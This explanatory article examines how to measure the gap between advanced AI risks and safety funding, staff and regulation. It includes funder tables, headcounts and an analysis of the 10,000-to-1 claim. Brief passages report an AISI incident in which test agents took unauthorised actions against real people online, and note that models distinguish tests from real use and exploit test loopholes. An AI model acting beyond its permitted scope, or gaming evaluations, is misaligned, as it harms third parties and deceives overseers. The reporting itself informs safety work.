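# Measuring the gap between advanced AI risks and existing safety funding and regulation

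## What a gap between AI risk and safety effort means

The gap between AI risk and safety effort is the difference between the danger that advanced AI poses and the money, people and rules that companies, governments and charities devote to reducing it. Advanced AI, also called frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the systems that developers build on them. Much of the effort is safety research, which aims to stop AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control, but testing, laws and technical standards also count. Safety research is usually contrasted with capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more. Many researchers and officials believe the gap is large, while others think it is small or doubt that anyone can measure it.

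Anyone who claims that the safety effort is too small needs a measure of the risk, a measure of the effort and some rule for comparing them.

### The risks

World leaders meeting at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023 asked for a shared scientific account of what advanced AI might do. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026 with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies. It sorts the risks into three groups.

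Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to do harm. Criminals already use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, although nobody has systematic figures on how often. Hackers, some of them linked to states, use it in cyberattacks, and it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. The gravest cases concern weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons. It is hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting materials and doing the laboratory work still holds novices back.

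Malfunctions occur when an AI system causes harm that nobody intended. Everyday examples are invented facts, faulty code and bad advice. The most extreme example is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of that time weren't capable of this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision.

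A smaller malfunction followed in July 2026 at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), a government body that tests advanced models. In its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI disclosed that it had set several models the same cybersecurity challenge 122 times, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems and contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. This was not loss of control in the sense above, because staff could stop the agents, but it happened at an institution whose job is to look for such malfunctions.

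The last group is harm to society as a whole, which Bengio and colleagues call systemic risk. Here the damage comes from widespread use, and it can occur even if every system works as intended and no user means any harm. Automation might push down wages and employment, though economists disagree about how much. People who lean on AI tools may think less critically and trust the output too readily. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, so the same phrase can refer to quite different dangers.)

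This grouping affects every later count. Safety research, as defined above, mainly addresses misuse and malfunction, so a country could fund it generously and still do nothing about AI's effect on wages. The range of risks to include is also a choice. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition left them out to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Someone who counts work on bias as safety effort will get a larger total than someone who doesn't, even if both count correctly.

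### Measuring the risk side

A capability test gives a model a task that would be dangerous in the wrong hands and records whether it succeeds. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reported the results of its hardest such test of hacking ability to date. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that a model can attack without hurting anyone. AISI gave it stronger security controls than its earlier simulated networks and, unlike in those, did not plant a way in. According to the abstract of AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to find out whether a model could discover and exploit a way in by itself.

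Two OpenAI models breached AISI's hardened cyber range in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). No model had completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April 2026, so models went from an easy target to a hard one in about eight months.

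AISI's test is strong evidence that a capability exists and is cheap, but weak evidence about how many real companies will suffer a break-in. Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that public users meet, and an error in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and had automated protection, but it had no staff to notice an intruder and respond, no real users and none of the cloud services on which most organisations depend. But AISI also noted, according to Zorz, that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could all have improved the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's design, considered the evidence enough to urge organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

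Capability testing in general has the same problem. Results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the world, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap." Tests often overstate a model's abilities because real work is messier, but they can also miss abilities. By 2025 it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability might stay hidden until after release.

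Incident counts cover harm that has already happened or nearly happened. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compilation of AI statistics from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, draws on two of them. The AI Incident Database, whose human editors check each submission against a set threshold, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The OECD's monitor, which gathers incidents automatically from news in many languages, reached a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. The totals depend almost entirely on how incidents are counted, so only the direction of change deserves much trust.

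A rise in recorded incidents may not mean that AI is becoming less safe. Both counts depend on what journalists cover, and the hand-checked database leans towards English-language media and conspicuous cases. More people also use AI each year. If incidents rise by 55% while hours of use double, incidents per hour fall, although the total harm may still have grown. A raw count also gives a fake online shop and a fatal accident the same weight. In a survey of businesses reported by Stanford HAI, the share with any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among businesses with incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. These figures suggest that incidents are becoming concentrated in some firms rather than spreading to all of them, but the survey is weak evidence for either because it relies on what firms admit.

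Tests and incident counts can't measure the risk of a catastrophe that has never occurred, so people estimate its probability using models, forecasters or surveys of experts. Multiplying that probability by the loss gives the expected loss. For example, a 1% chance of an event that would kill a million people has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths. People disagree about the probability, not the multiplication. The risks that would do the most harm generally have the weakest evidence. Bengio and colleagues write that evidence for such risks comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis, whereas fraud with AI-generated media is well documented.

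### Three meanings of "gap"

People who say that safety effort falls short may have any of three things in mind.

The **spending ratio** is safety spending divided by some measure of total AI spending. It is the easiest of the three to quote, but also the easiest to misuse, because the result depends on the denominator. If a country spends $100 million on safety research, $2 billion on all AI research and $10 billion on AI altogether, including data centres, its spending ratio is 5% of research spending or 1% of all AI spending. A low ratio does not prove neglect, because there is no fixed correct share to compare it with.

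A **shortfall** is the difference between present effort and the effort required by a stated standard. This is closer to what most people mean by "too little", but someone has to supply the standard. It might be a regulator's estimate of the staff it needs, or an economic calculation of how much spending would repay its cost.

A **coverage gap** is a risk that no rule, standard or responsible body deals with. Even a well-funded regulator leaves a coverage gap if it has no legal power over, for example, models that a company uses only internally.

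The gap in safety spending can grow under one measure of need while shrinking under another. The invented figures below follow one country through a boom and then a slump, with the need for safety spending either fixed at $400 million a year or set at 4% of total AI spending.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | $100 million | $200 million | $150 million |
| Total AI spending | $10 billion | $30 billion | $15 billion |
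| Spending ratio | 1.0% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Shortfall, if the need is fixed | $300 million | $200 million | $250 million |
| Shortfall, if the need is 4% of the total | $300 million | $1,000 million | $450 million |
| Listed risks that no body deals with | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

In the second year, a minister could truthfully say that the gap had narrowed, and a critic that it had widened. Safety spending doubles while total spending triples, so the spending ratio gets worse. The shortfall shrinks by a third if the need is fixed, but more than triples if the need grows with the industry. Meanwhile, a new law makes an existing regulator responsible for two neglected risks, which narrows the coverage gap at almost no cost.

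In the third year, safety spending falls by a quarter, but the ratio returns to its starting level because the rest of the industry has shrunk faster.

Whether the need for safety work is fixed or grows with the industry is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between risks. A method for making models refuse dangerous requests might cost about the same to develop whether a thousand people use the model or a billion, but the total cost of checking each new model before release rises with the number of models. If more spending on AI also brings more dangerous capabilities, the need may grow faster than the spending.

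### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Safety effort can be measured by its inputs, outputs or outcomes. Inputs are money, staff and compute, the computing power that researchers use to train, study and run models. Outputs are what the work produces, such as papers, tests, standards and laws. Outcomes are the changes the work is meant to achieve, which here means less risk. A government might double the budget of its testing body (an input), and the body might then test twice as many models (an output). If companies release the models unchanged, the extra testing has not reduced risk (the outcome).

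Nearly all available measures concern inputs, mostly for practical reasons. Money and staff appear in budgets, grant records and payrolls, and a dollar or a working year means roughly the same thing across organisations. Outputs can be counted but are hard to compare. Bengio and colleagues record that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks state which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them, but the total counts strict and vague frameworks equally. Test results are also hard to compare. When Stanford HAI compared seven leading models, it found that nearly all the developers published scores on the standard tests of general ability, while most of the entries for shared tests of safety and related qualities were blank. Only one model had results on more than two of those shared tests. Stanford HAI notes that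 the companies do run their own tests but rarely publish them in a form that allows comparison.

Outcomes are even harder to measure, and better record-keeping would not solve the problem. Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and that excellent safety work cuts it to 0.5%. Over ten years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe rises from about 90% to about 95%. An observer who sees no catastrophe in that decade learns almost nothing about whether the work succeeded, because that was the likely result either way. Aviation regulators can count accidents per million flights because there are many flights and enough accidents. The same approach could in principle work for frequent harms such as AI-assisted fraud, given better data, but it cannot work for the rarest and worst harms, which are the ones that most worry people who speak of a gap.

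Measures of the gap use inputs, such as funding, as a proxy for outcomes, so they can overstate or understate how much risk is being reduced. Money may go to work that reduces no risk, while an inexpensive change, such as a company's decision to delay a release, may reduce risk considerably without appearing in any budget.

### Two starting points

People who think safety effort lags far behind risk usually point first to speed. Within eight months, AI went from being able to hack a weakly defended network to being able to hack a hardened one, while a law or technical standard commonly takes years. Stanford HAI concluded that work to make AI safe and accountable was growing but not keeping pace with deployment. They also argue that incentives make the problem worse. Developers have commercial reasons to withhold information and to put speed ahead of caution, and the benefits of safety work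 go largely to people who don't pay for it, so the market alone will fund too little of it. Some mistakes are also permanent. A company cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) once it has published them. If society waits for conclusive evidence of a danger, it may not get that evidence until a disaster happens.

The opposing view makes two separate claims. The first is that the risk is overstated, because tests run with safeguards off and no defenders present measure what could happen in a laboratory, and the case for the most extreme outcomes rests heavily on theory. The second is that ordinary engineering and existing law already deal with much of the danger. A company that makes its model follow instructions more reliably, or patches a weakness in its software, reduces risk but may never label the expense "safety". Fraud and computer intrusion are crimes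 whatever tool the criminal uses, and courts can hold a negligent firm liable for damage. On this view, a low spending ratio mainly shows that only a small part of the safety work has been counted. New rules also have drawbacks, and legislators who write them before anyone understands the problem may lock in measures that do not help.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" because acting early risks entrenching ineffective measures, while acting late leaves people exposed. They make no policy recommendations.

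Much of the disagreement is about whether there will be warning before the worst harms. Engineers and courts learn well from failures that are frequent, small and recoverable. People who expect AI to fail in this way can reasonably trust institutions to catch up, but those who expect the first serious failure to be too large to recover from cannot, and will want safety efforts in place beforehand. The incident at AISI in July 2026 is consistent with both expectations. Staff responded within about an hour of discovering it and published an account a week later, as an institution that learns from failures should. However, they discovered that their agents were acting against real people only after the agents had started doing so.

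## Counting the money spent on safety research

Nobody publishes an official worldwide total for spending on safety research, so anyone estimating it has to add up what donors, governments and companies disclose and guess at the rest.

### How to build a total

The best-known attempt to count spending on AI safety research is Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023, updated January 2025). Its figures are out of date because funding has since grown several times over, but later counts have been made in much the same way.

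McAleese counted research on risks from advanced AI, especially threats to humanity's survival, and left out fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. One commenter called this a bad definition, arguing that research is only one part of the effort to keep AI from doing harm.

He then searched the grant databases of the large charitable funders and added up the relevant grants for each year. For 2023 he attributed about $46 million to Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and about $30 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which was then funded mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which specialised in small grants, gave away $6.67 million. He judged that about two-thirds of its grants concerned AI safety, so he counted $4.3 million.

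These rows overlap because Open Philanthropy gave LTFF $3.1 million in 2023, which LTFF then passed on, so a simple sum counts that money twice. McAleese removed such transfers, which leaves about $77 million from the three funds. Multi-year grants also distort the annual figures. In 2021 Open Philanthropy recorded a five-year, $11 million grant to a research centre at Berkeley, so the database shows a spike in 2021 and nothing afterwards.

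The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $20 million safety research programme for 2023 and 2024, with $5 million of it from Open Philanthropy. McAleese estimated spending on other academic research at about $1 million a year, but he had little evidence for this figure. His model's estimates for academic funding ranged from $220,000 to $64 million, because universities do a great deal of work on making AI systems reliable and understandable, and how much of that counts as safety research is a matter of opinion.

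Companies were harder still, since they did not publish their safety budgets. McAleese estimated them from staff numbers:

company safety spending ≈ safety staff × median salary × 2

The factor of two allows for taxes, offices, compute and other costs. It is a rule of thumb based on two research charities, whose tax returns showed total expenses of 1.6 and 3.3 times wages. For Google DeepMind, he assumed 5 to 20 safety researchers with a median salary of $200,000, so each cost the company $400,000 a year. Similar guesses for OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, brought the total to $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He thought this was probably too low, because AI companies spend far more on compute than charities do.

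Without the overlaps, these amounts total a little under $120 million for 2023, and more than a quarter of that is the guess about four companies. Such totals can also contain arithmetic errors. A reader who compiled a similar table for 2024 gave the total as $169 million until another reader pointed out that the rows added up to $189 million.

### The money in 2025 and 2026

The most current list is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November 2026. Manifund is a crowdfunding platform that makes grants itself, so it appears in its own list. The table gives the bulletin's figures in millions of dollars and combines the four smallest funders.

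| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
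| **Sum** | **566** | **1,852** |

The 2025 sum is about seven times what McAleese found at three large funds in 2023. The 2026 forecast is more than three times the 2025 sum and over half of the $3.5 billion that Manifund's grant database, Trace, has recorded since 2007. Whether the field can spend so much more so quickly depends on its absorptive capacity, meaning how much extra money it can use well before returns fall sharply.

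The 2025 column is a rough record, but the 2026 column mixes targets, extrapolations and guesses. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is an allocation for all catastrophic risks, not just AI. Its public database showed about $287 million of relevant grants for 2026 by mid-October. Three large awards announced elsewhere, including $160 million to the organisation Resolution, add at least $240 million. One of the three runs for two years. Publicly identifiable grants therefore totalled just over half of the $1 billion, even with both years of that award included.

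Spending by the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is harder to check. The foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for what it calls AI resilience, and Manifund estimated $250 million for the year. Five months later, the foundation had not published a list of recipients. Its programme also covers defence against biological threats and AI's effect on young people, so some of the money may not go to safety research.

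Forecasts for the other funders have changed a lot. The summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast $350 million for Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors. Manifund reached that figure by doubling a half-year rise of $177 million in the running total on Longview's website. The November forecast of $200 million comes from a target in Longview's old hiring materials, and may well be too low if the website was right. The forecast for SFF rose from $30 million to $64 million after SFF published its recommendations.

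Even so, the growth is probably real. If Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation each give only half the amount projected in the table, the 2026 total will still be $1.2 billion, twice the 2025 total.

Government research programmes are small beside these sums, and private donors often share the cost. In the UK, AISI runs the Alignment Project, a pooled research fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. ARIA, the UK government's agency for high-risk research, joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others in a call for research on the safety of many AI systems interacting, worth up to $10 million across all the funders. In the US, NSF and the military research agency DARPA offer universities awards of about $1.5 million each through a programme called AI Forge. (The budgets of government testing bodies are larger, but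 they pay for more than research.)

One of the largest new commitments is in compute rather than cash. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised compute "valued at $250 million" over five years for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year by Nvidia's own valuation, and Manifund leaves it out of the table.

### How few donors there are

Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the 2025 total and accounts for 54% of the 2026 forecast. The five largest funders account for 89% of the forecast.

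Counting institutions understates how concentrated the funding is. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million in SFF's main 2026 round and joined the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new fund that chooses grants in a similar way. If the couple lost their fortune or their interest in the field, more than half of its charitable income would be at risk, and several apparent alternatives to Coefficient Giving would also shrink.

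A dominant donor's limits also determine which work the field neglects. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* says that Good Ventures, the field's main donor, is not well placed to support some areas and organisations. It claims that other donors can therefore find opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. Coefficient Giving is seeking partners and so has an interest in making this claim, but the reasoning is plausible, because a project that the main donor cannot fund for political or reputational reasons may be both good and short of money.

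The OpenAI Foundation's arrival spreads the funding more widely, but its wealth depends on the success of a company whose models safety researchers are supposed to examine. Astralis, by contrast, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

### Where the totals go wrong

The most familiar error is counting money more than once when it passes through several organizations. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments to one research charity from Coefficient Giving, SFF, Schmidt Sciences and other funders, including a pooled fund backed by AI companies. A total that includes both FAR.AI's income and its donors' spending counts the same $30 million twice. If it also includes the companies' payments into the pooled fund, it counts part of that money three times.

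Double counting has a modest effect on the table above. BlueDot Impact, Manifund and the successor to LTFF, which all pass on other people's money, expect to give about $23 million between them in 2026. If every dollar of that also appeared in another row, the total would be about 1% too high. Longview is a larger concern, because it and the donors it advises may both report the same grant.

A larger problem is that a grant for AI safety does not necessarily pay for research. Coefficient Giving says that in 2025 it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes training, events and career advice. All of these may reduce risk, but not all of them are research. The table's total for SFF is also too broad because it counts all of SFF's 2025 money, of which about $29 million went to AI and the rest to biosecurity and other causes.

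Some organisations are hard to classify even when their full accounts are available. Epoch AI's *Funders* records $22.7 million of general support from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch AI studies how fast AI is advancing, which helps people prepare for it. But it also received a small grant for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for AI models, which can also give developers a new target for improving those models.

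Political spending is easier to separate from research funding, but headlines obscure the difference. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on US election campaigns in the 2026 cycle. This was more than SFF gave to all causes in 2025, but it supported candidates who favour regulation, and none of it funded research. Anyone measuring the whole effort to reduce AI risk could reasonably include it, provided they also rename the total.

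Research that serves both safety and capability is harder to count. McAleese credited OpenAI with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The technique reduces harmful answers, but it also makes a chatbot more useful and so easier to sell. A commenter on McAleese's post suspected that companies fund such work only because a useful AI system has to be steerable. Counting its full cost as safety spending makes a company look more committed to safety than it is, but leaving it out entirely ignores a real reduction in harm.

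There is no agreed way to separate spending on safety from spending on capability. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a regulator who decides how much compute should go to safety. In that model, the regulator loses little by committing to a constant rule as long as safety work does not also advance capability. When it does, the size of that loss changes, and so does the set of allocations feasible for the regulator. A rule that reserved a share of compute for safety would therefore have different effects depending on which projects a company counted as safety.

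The largest uncertainty, much larger than the dispute over regranting, is how much companies spend on their own safety work. The table's $566 million for 2025 excludes this work. OpenAI reportedly spent about $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or roughly $13 billion at a yearly rate. If 5% of that went to safety (an invented share, for illustration), OpenAI alone would have spent about $670 million, more than all the listed funders together. At 1%, it would have spent about $130 million. The leading companies do not publish accounts that would settle the question.

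### Spending ratios

A spending ratio inherits all these problems and adds the choice of denominator. Here are four versions.

| Safety spending | Compared with | Spending ratio | Dollars compared with each safety dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed funders, 2026 forecast: $1.85 billion | US capital spending on AI, 2026 forecast: $600 billion | 0.3% | 324 |
| NSF's safety programme, 2023: $10 million | NSF's computer science budget: about $1 billion | 1% | 100 |
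| Listed funders, 2025: $566 million | OpenAI's research and development, 2025: about $13 billion | 4% | 24 |
| Listed funders, 2025: $566 million | NSF's computer science budget: about $1 billion | 57% | 2 |

The figure for capital spending, which is mostly for data centres, comes from analysts whom Market Realist cites by way of Fortune. Comparing safety grants with this figure gives the lowest ratio, but it is the worst comparison because most of a data centre's cost is not research. A data centre lasts for years and is used much of the time to answer customers' questions.

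OpenAI's research budget is a more similar type of spending, but it belongs to one company, while the safety money comes from a dozen funders and goes to hundreds of recipients. Adding other developers' budgets to the denominator would lower the ratio, and adding the companies' spending on their own safety teams to the numerator would raise it. Nobody outside the companies can say which change would be larger.

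The two NSF rows use the same denominator and differ by a factor of 57. NSF's own safety programme was 1% of its computer science budget, or 0.75% without Open Philanthropy's contribution, which suggests that safety was a minor interest of American public science in 2023. Private donors in 2025 gave more than half as much as NSF's entire computer science budget. (NSF's budget covers all of computer science, so the ratio for AI research alone would be higher in both rows.)

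Ratios are more useful for tracking change, if the method stays roughly the same. According to CFG, a European think tank, large technology companies spent nearly €150 billion on AI infrastructure in the first three quarters of 2024. At that pace they would have spent about $215 billion over the year, or roughly 1,100 times the $189 million in the reader's table for 2024. The ratio for 2026 is 324, or about 490 if the two largest donors give only half of what Manifund expects. The definitions do not match exactly, since the 2024 spending figure covers large technology companies and the 2026 figure covers the US. But the difference is big enough to suggest that charitable safety funding has grown faster than spending on data centres since 2024, which is evidence against the common assumption that the ratio can only get worse.

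### The claim of 10,000 to 1

Campaigners often say that the world spends 10,000 times as much on making AI more capable as on making it safe. They usually attribute the figure to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook.

*Safety Research & Resources*, a web page that compiles statistics about the field, attributes the ratio to Russell but gives no date, occasion or calculation, and his first statement of it remains untraced. He has certainly made the general point. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* describes him contrasting the vast investment in superhuman ability with investment in human control. But Russell (2024) gave no ratio in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk on this subject.

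The quoted ratio of AI research funding to safety research funding used to be much smaller. A 2017 post, *Couldn't the money spent on AI safety research be better spend on, say, AI research?*, put it at about 100 to 1.

The larger number probably comes from two figures that appear next to it in *Safety Research & Resources*, which says that companies spend more than $100 billion on building human-level AI and that public-sector safety research receives about $10 million. Dividing $100 billion by $10 million gives 10,000. But this compares private spending on capability with public spending on safety, so it leaves out charities and the companies' own safety teams.

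Other figures on the same page correct the comparison. The page estimates total safety funding at $250 million to $400 million a year, which makes the ratio between 250 to 1 and 400 to 1. It also lists about $160 million of government safety programmes, sixteen times the public-sector figure used in the comparison. *Safety Spending at Scale*, another page on the same site, starts from a ratio of 100 to 1. The site is a weak source for any of these numbers, but its inconsistent figures show how much the ratio depends on what the compiler includes.

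Russell's own figures do not give a ratio of 10,000 to 1 either. In an interview with Bello (2024), *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1*, he cited estimates that total spending on AI development would reach $500 billion by the end of that year. At 10,000 to 1, total safety spending up to then would have to be $50 million. Open Philanthropy alone had given about $336 million by then, according to McAleese, which lowers the ratio to about 1,500 to 1 before counting other funders. With US capital spending of $600 billion in 2026, the ratio would require total safety spending of $60 million, which is less than SFF recommended in a single round.

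A defender of the 10,000 to 1 ratio could reply that most of this money does not buy safety in Russell's sense. In his 2024 talk, Russell called it hopeless to take an AI system that nobody understands and try to make it safe. He wants developers to build systems from parts they understand and to prove mathematically that the systems will not cross certain lines. If only such work counts, the total for safety spending falls steeply and a ratio in the thousands may be right. But counting only such work is a judgement about which research will succeed, and people who repeat the ratio present it as a fact about budgets. The ratio is wrong by a factor of at least ten, and probably more, as a description of what donors, governments and companies spend under the name of AI safety.

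### Cheap research and expensive models

Even a correct ratio of safety spending to AI development spending may mislead, because a frontier model requires enormous numbers of chips and the electricity to run them, while some safety research requires only a few people and access to a model. A low ratio therefore doesn't by itself show that safety research is underfunded.

One remedy is to exclude compute from both safety spending and developers' research spending. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies report compute as a percentage of their total research and development spending, and argues that separating it from labour is straightforward accounting. The proposal is meant to help track how far AI systems are replacing human researchers, but the same figure would be useful here. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on research, 75% of it on compute, and safety organisations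 spend $500 million, 20% of it on compute. Safety spending is then 5% of the developer's research spending. Without compute, the comparison is $400 million to $2.5 billion, or 16%, which is more than three times the original ratio.

The objection is strong against the ratio based on data centres but weaker against comparisons of research with research. It also assumes that safety research is cheap by nature, when some of it is cheap only because the researchers cannot afford anything more expensive. Studying how a frontier model behaves during training, or testing whether a safeguard still works on a much larger model, takes the same scarce chips that developers use to build models. Nvidia's gift of compute suggests that safety researchers need it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* includes in the cost of safety work the services that customers lose when the research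 delays a finished model, a loss that no grant database records.

How much safety should cost also depends on whether it is part of building AI systems or a check on them afterwards. The 2017 post points out that civil engineers do not have a separate name for "building bridges that don't fall down". Russell takes the same view of AI and has called for companies that build provably safe systems on a scale comparable to today's developers. If he is right, adequate safety work would cost about as much as AI development itself, and a few billion dollars of grants would be far too little. If safety work mostly means testing and correcting models that others have already paid for, a few per cent of development spending could be ample.

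## Counting safety researchers and papers

Counting people avoids one weakness of spending ratios, which is that they depend on how many chips the research needs. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), one person's full-time work for a year, so two people who each give half their time to safety make one FTE. Counting papers measures output instead, and makes safety research easier to compare with the rest of AI research because the same databases hold both.

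### The headcounts

McAleese, who compiled the funding estimate for 2023, has counted the field's staff twice. He listed every organisation he could find, estimated the full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each from its team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, and added them up. For 2022 he got about 300 FTEs in technical research and 100 in other work, such as policy and advocacy. For 2025 he got about 600 and 500. Most of the technical organisations on the 2025 list had ten people or fewer, and the largest, AISI, had 50.

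Readers who worked in the field found both overcounts and undercounts in McAleese's list. He had put the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at 25 FTEs, but someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of them dealt with advanced AI. McAleese replied that he had guessed what fraction of each broad organisation's staff worked on safety, and might have guessed too high. One insider estimated that the Center for Human-Compatible AI had about 18 technical FTEs, while the list gave it 10. An academic thought the undercounting was worse overall, because many university researchers work on safety without belonging to a self-described safety organisation.

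The count is weakest for companies. One reader asked why McAleese had included Google DeepMind but left out the teams at other developers, and he agreed to add more of them. His technical list includes 40 safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and has no entry for xAI.

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March 2026, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. McAleese counted 85 at the same companies. Mentat also gives a figure of roughly 200 for OpenAI, thirteen times McAleese's. Six months of hiring is unlikely to explain so large a difference.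 McAleese looked for teams that do technical research full-time, whereas Olson's definition is unclear and may include people who moderate content or write policy. Using her count for these companies would raise his technical total from 620 to about 900.

Safety researchers at companies may soon become harder to count. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that OpenAI merged its safety and research work under a new vice-president in July 2026. After such a merger, outsiders cannot easily tell whether safety work has spread through the company or shrunk.

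A full count for 2026 is hard to find. In April of that year, someone who went through about three years of posts on hiring in the field found no reliable one. She estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish safety research fellowships during the year, about twice McAleese's total for the whole field. If even half of them stay in the field, his 2025 figures are already far too low.

### How fast the field is growing

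To estimate growth, McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the technical totals, which assumes the same percentage growth every year. The best fit was 21%. A straight line fitted the non-technical totals well. The choice of curve greatly affects forecasts. Starting from 600 technical FTEs in 2025, growth of 21% a year gives about 1,560 in 2030, while adding 100 people a year, the average since 2022, gives 1,100.

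One reader thought growth seemed to be levelling off in 2025. McAleese reasonably answered that he had compiled the list in September, so it missed organisations founded later in the year. The early figures have a bigger problem. He assumed that every organisation had always had its present staff, which inflates the early totals and makes growth look slower than it was. The model gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. It also shows about 50 people in the field in 2015, but a reader who was there remembered 30 at most, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

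When revising his count, he also keeps finding people whom earlier lists missed. Another reader extrapolated from this pattern and suggested that the 2025 count was probably 50–100% too low, which would put the technical total at 900 to 1,200.

Readers also disagreed about what to compare the total with. One compared it with the 690,900 FTEs in green jobs in the UK alone in 2023. McAleese pointed out that the Apollo programme needed about 400,000 people, while one person discovered the law of gravitation. A more useful comparison is with the number of people who make AI more capable. A reader estimated that this number was growing by 30–40% a year, based partly on OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000. If that is right, safety researchers are a shrinking share of the AI workforce.

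### What share of papers concern safety

Researchers measure the share of papers about safety by choosing a body of papers, defining safety, and sorting the papers by keyword or with a trained classifier.

The most widely used figures come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO had staff label a sample of articles as safety research or not. It wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, and kept those that were right about at least 74% of the articles they flagged. ETO used these rules to label a larger set of articles, trained a classifier on that set, and used the classifier to sort all the English-language AI articles in its database.

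ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* (April 2024) found about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, also 2%. The often-quoted range of 1–3% comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, *Science*, 2024), which cites two earlier works for it but shows no calculation. ETO's 2% figure, published a month earlier, is in the middle of that range. The *Science* article also called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

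ETO's data now cover 2019–2024, and its country figures suggest that safety made up about 3% of AI articles in that period. The US produced 11,829 safety articles, which ETO gives as 21% of the world total, so there were about 56,000 worldwide. China produced 459,932 articles on AI of all kinds, 25% of the world total, which implies about 1.84 million worldwide.

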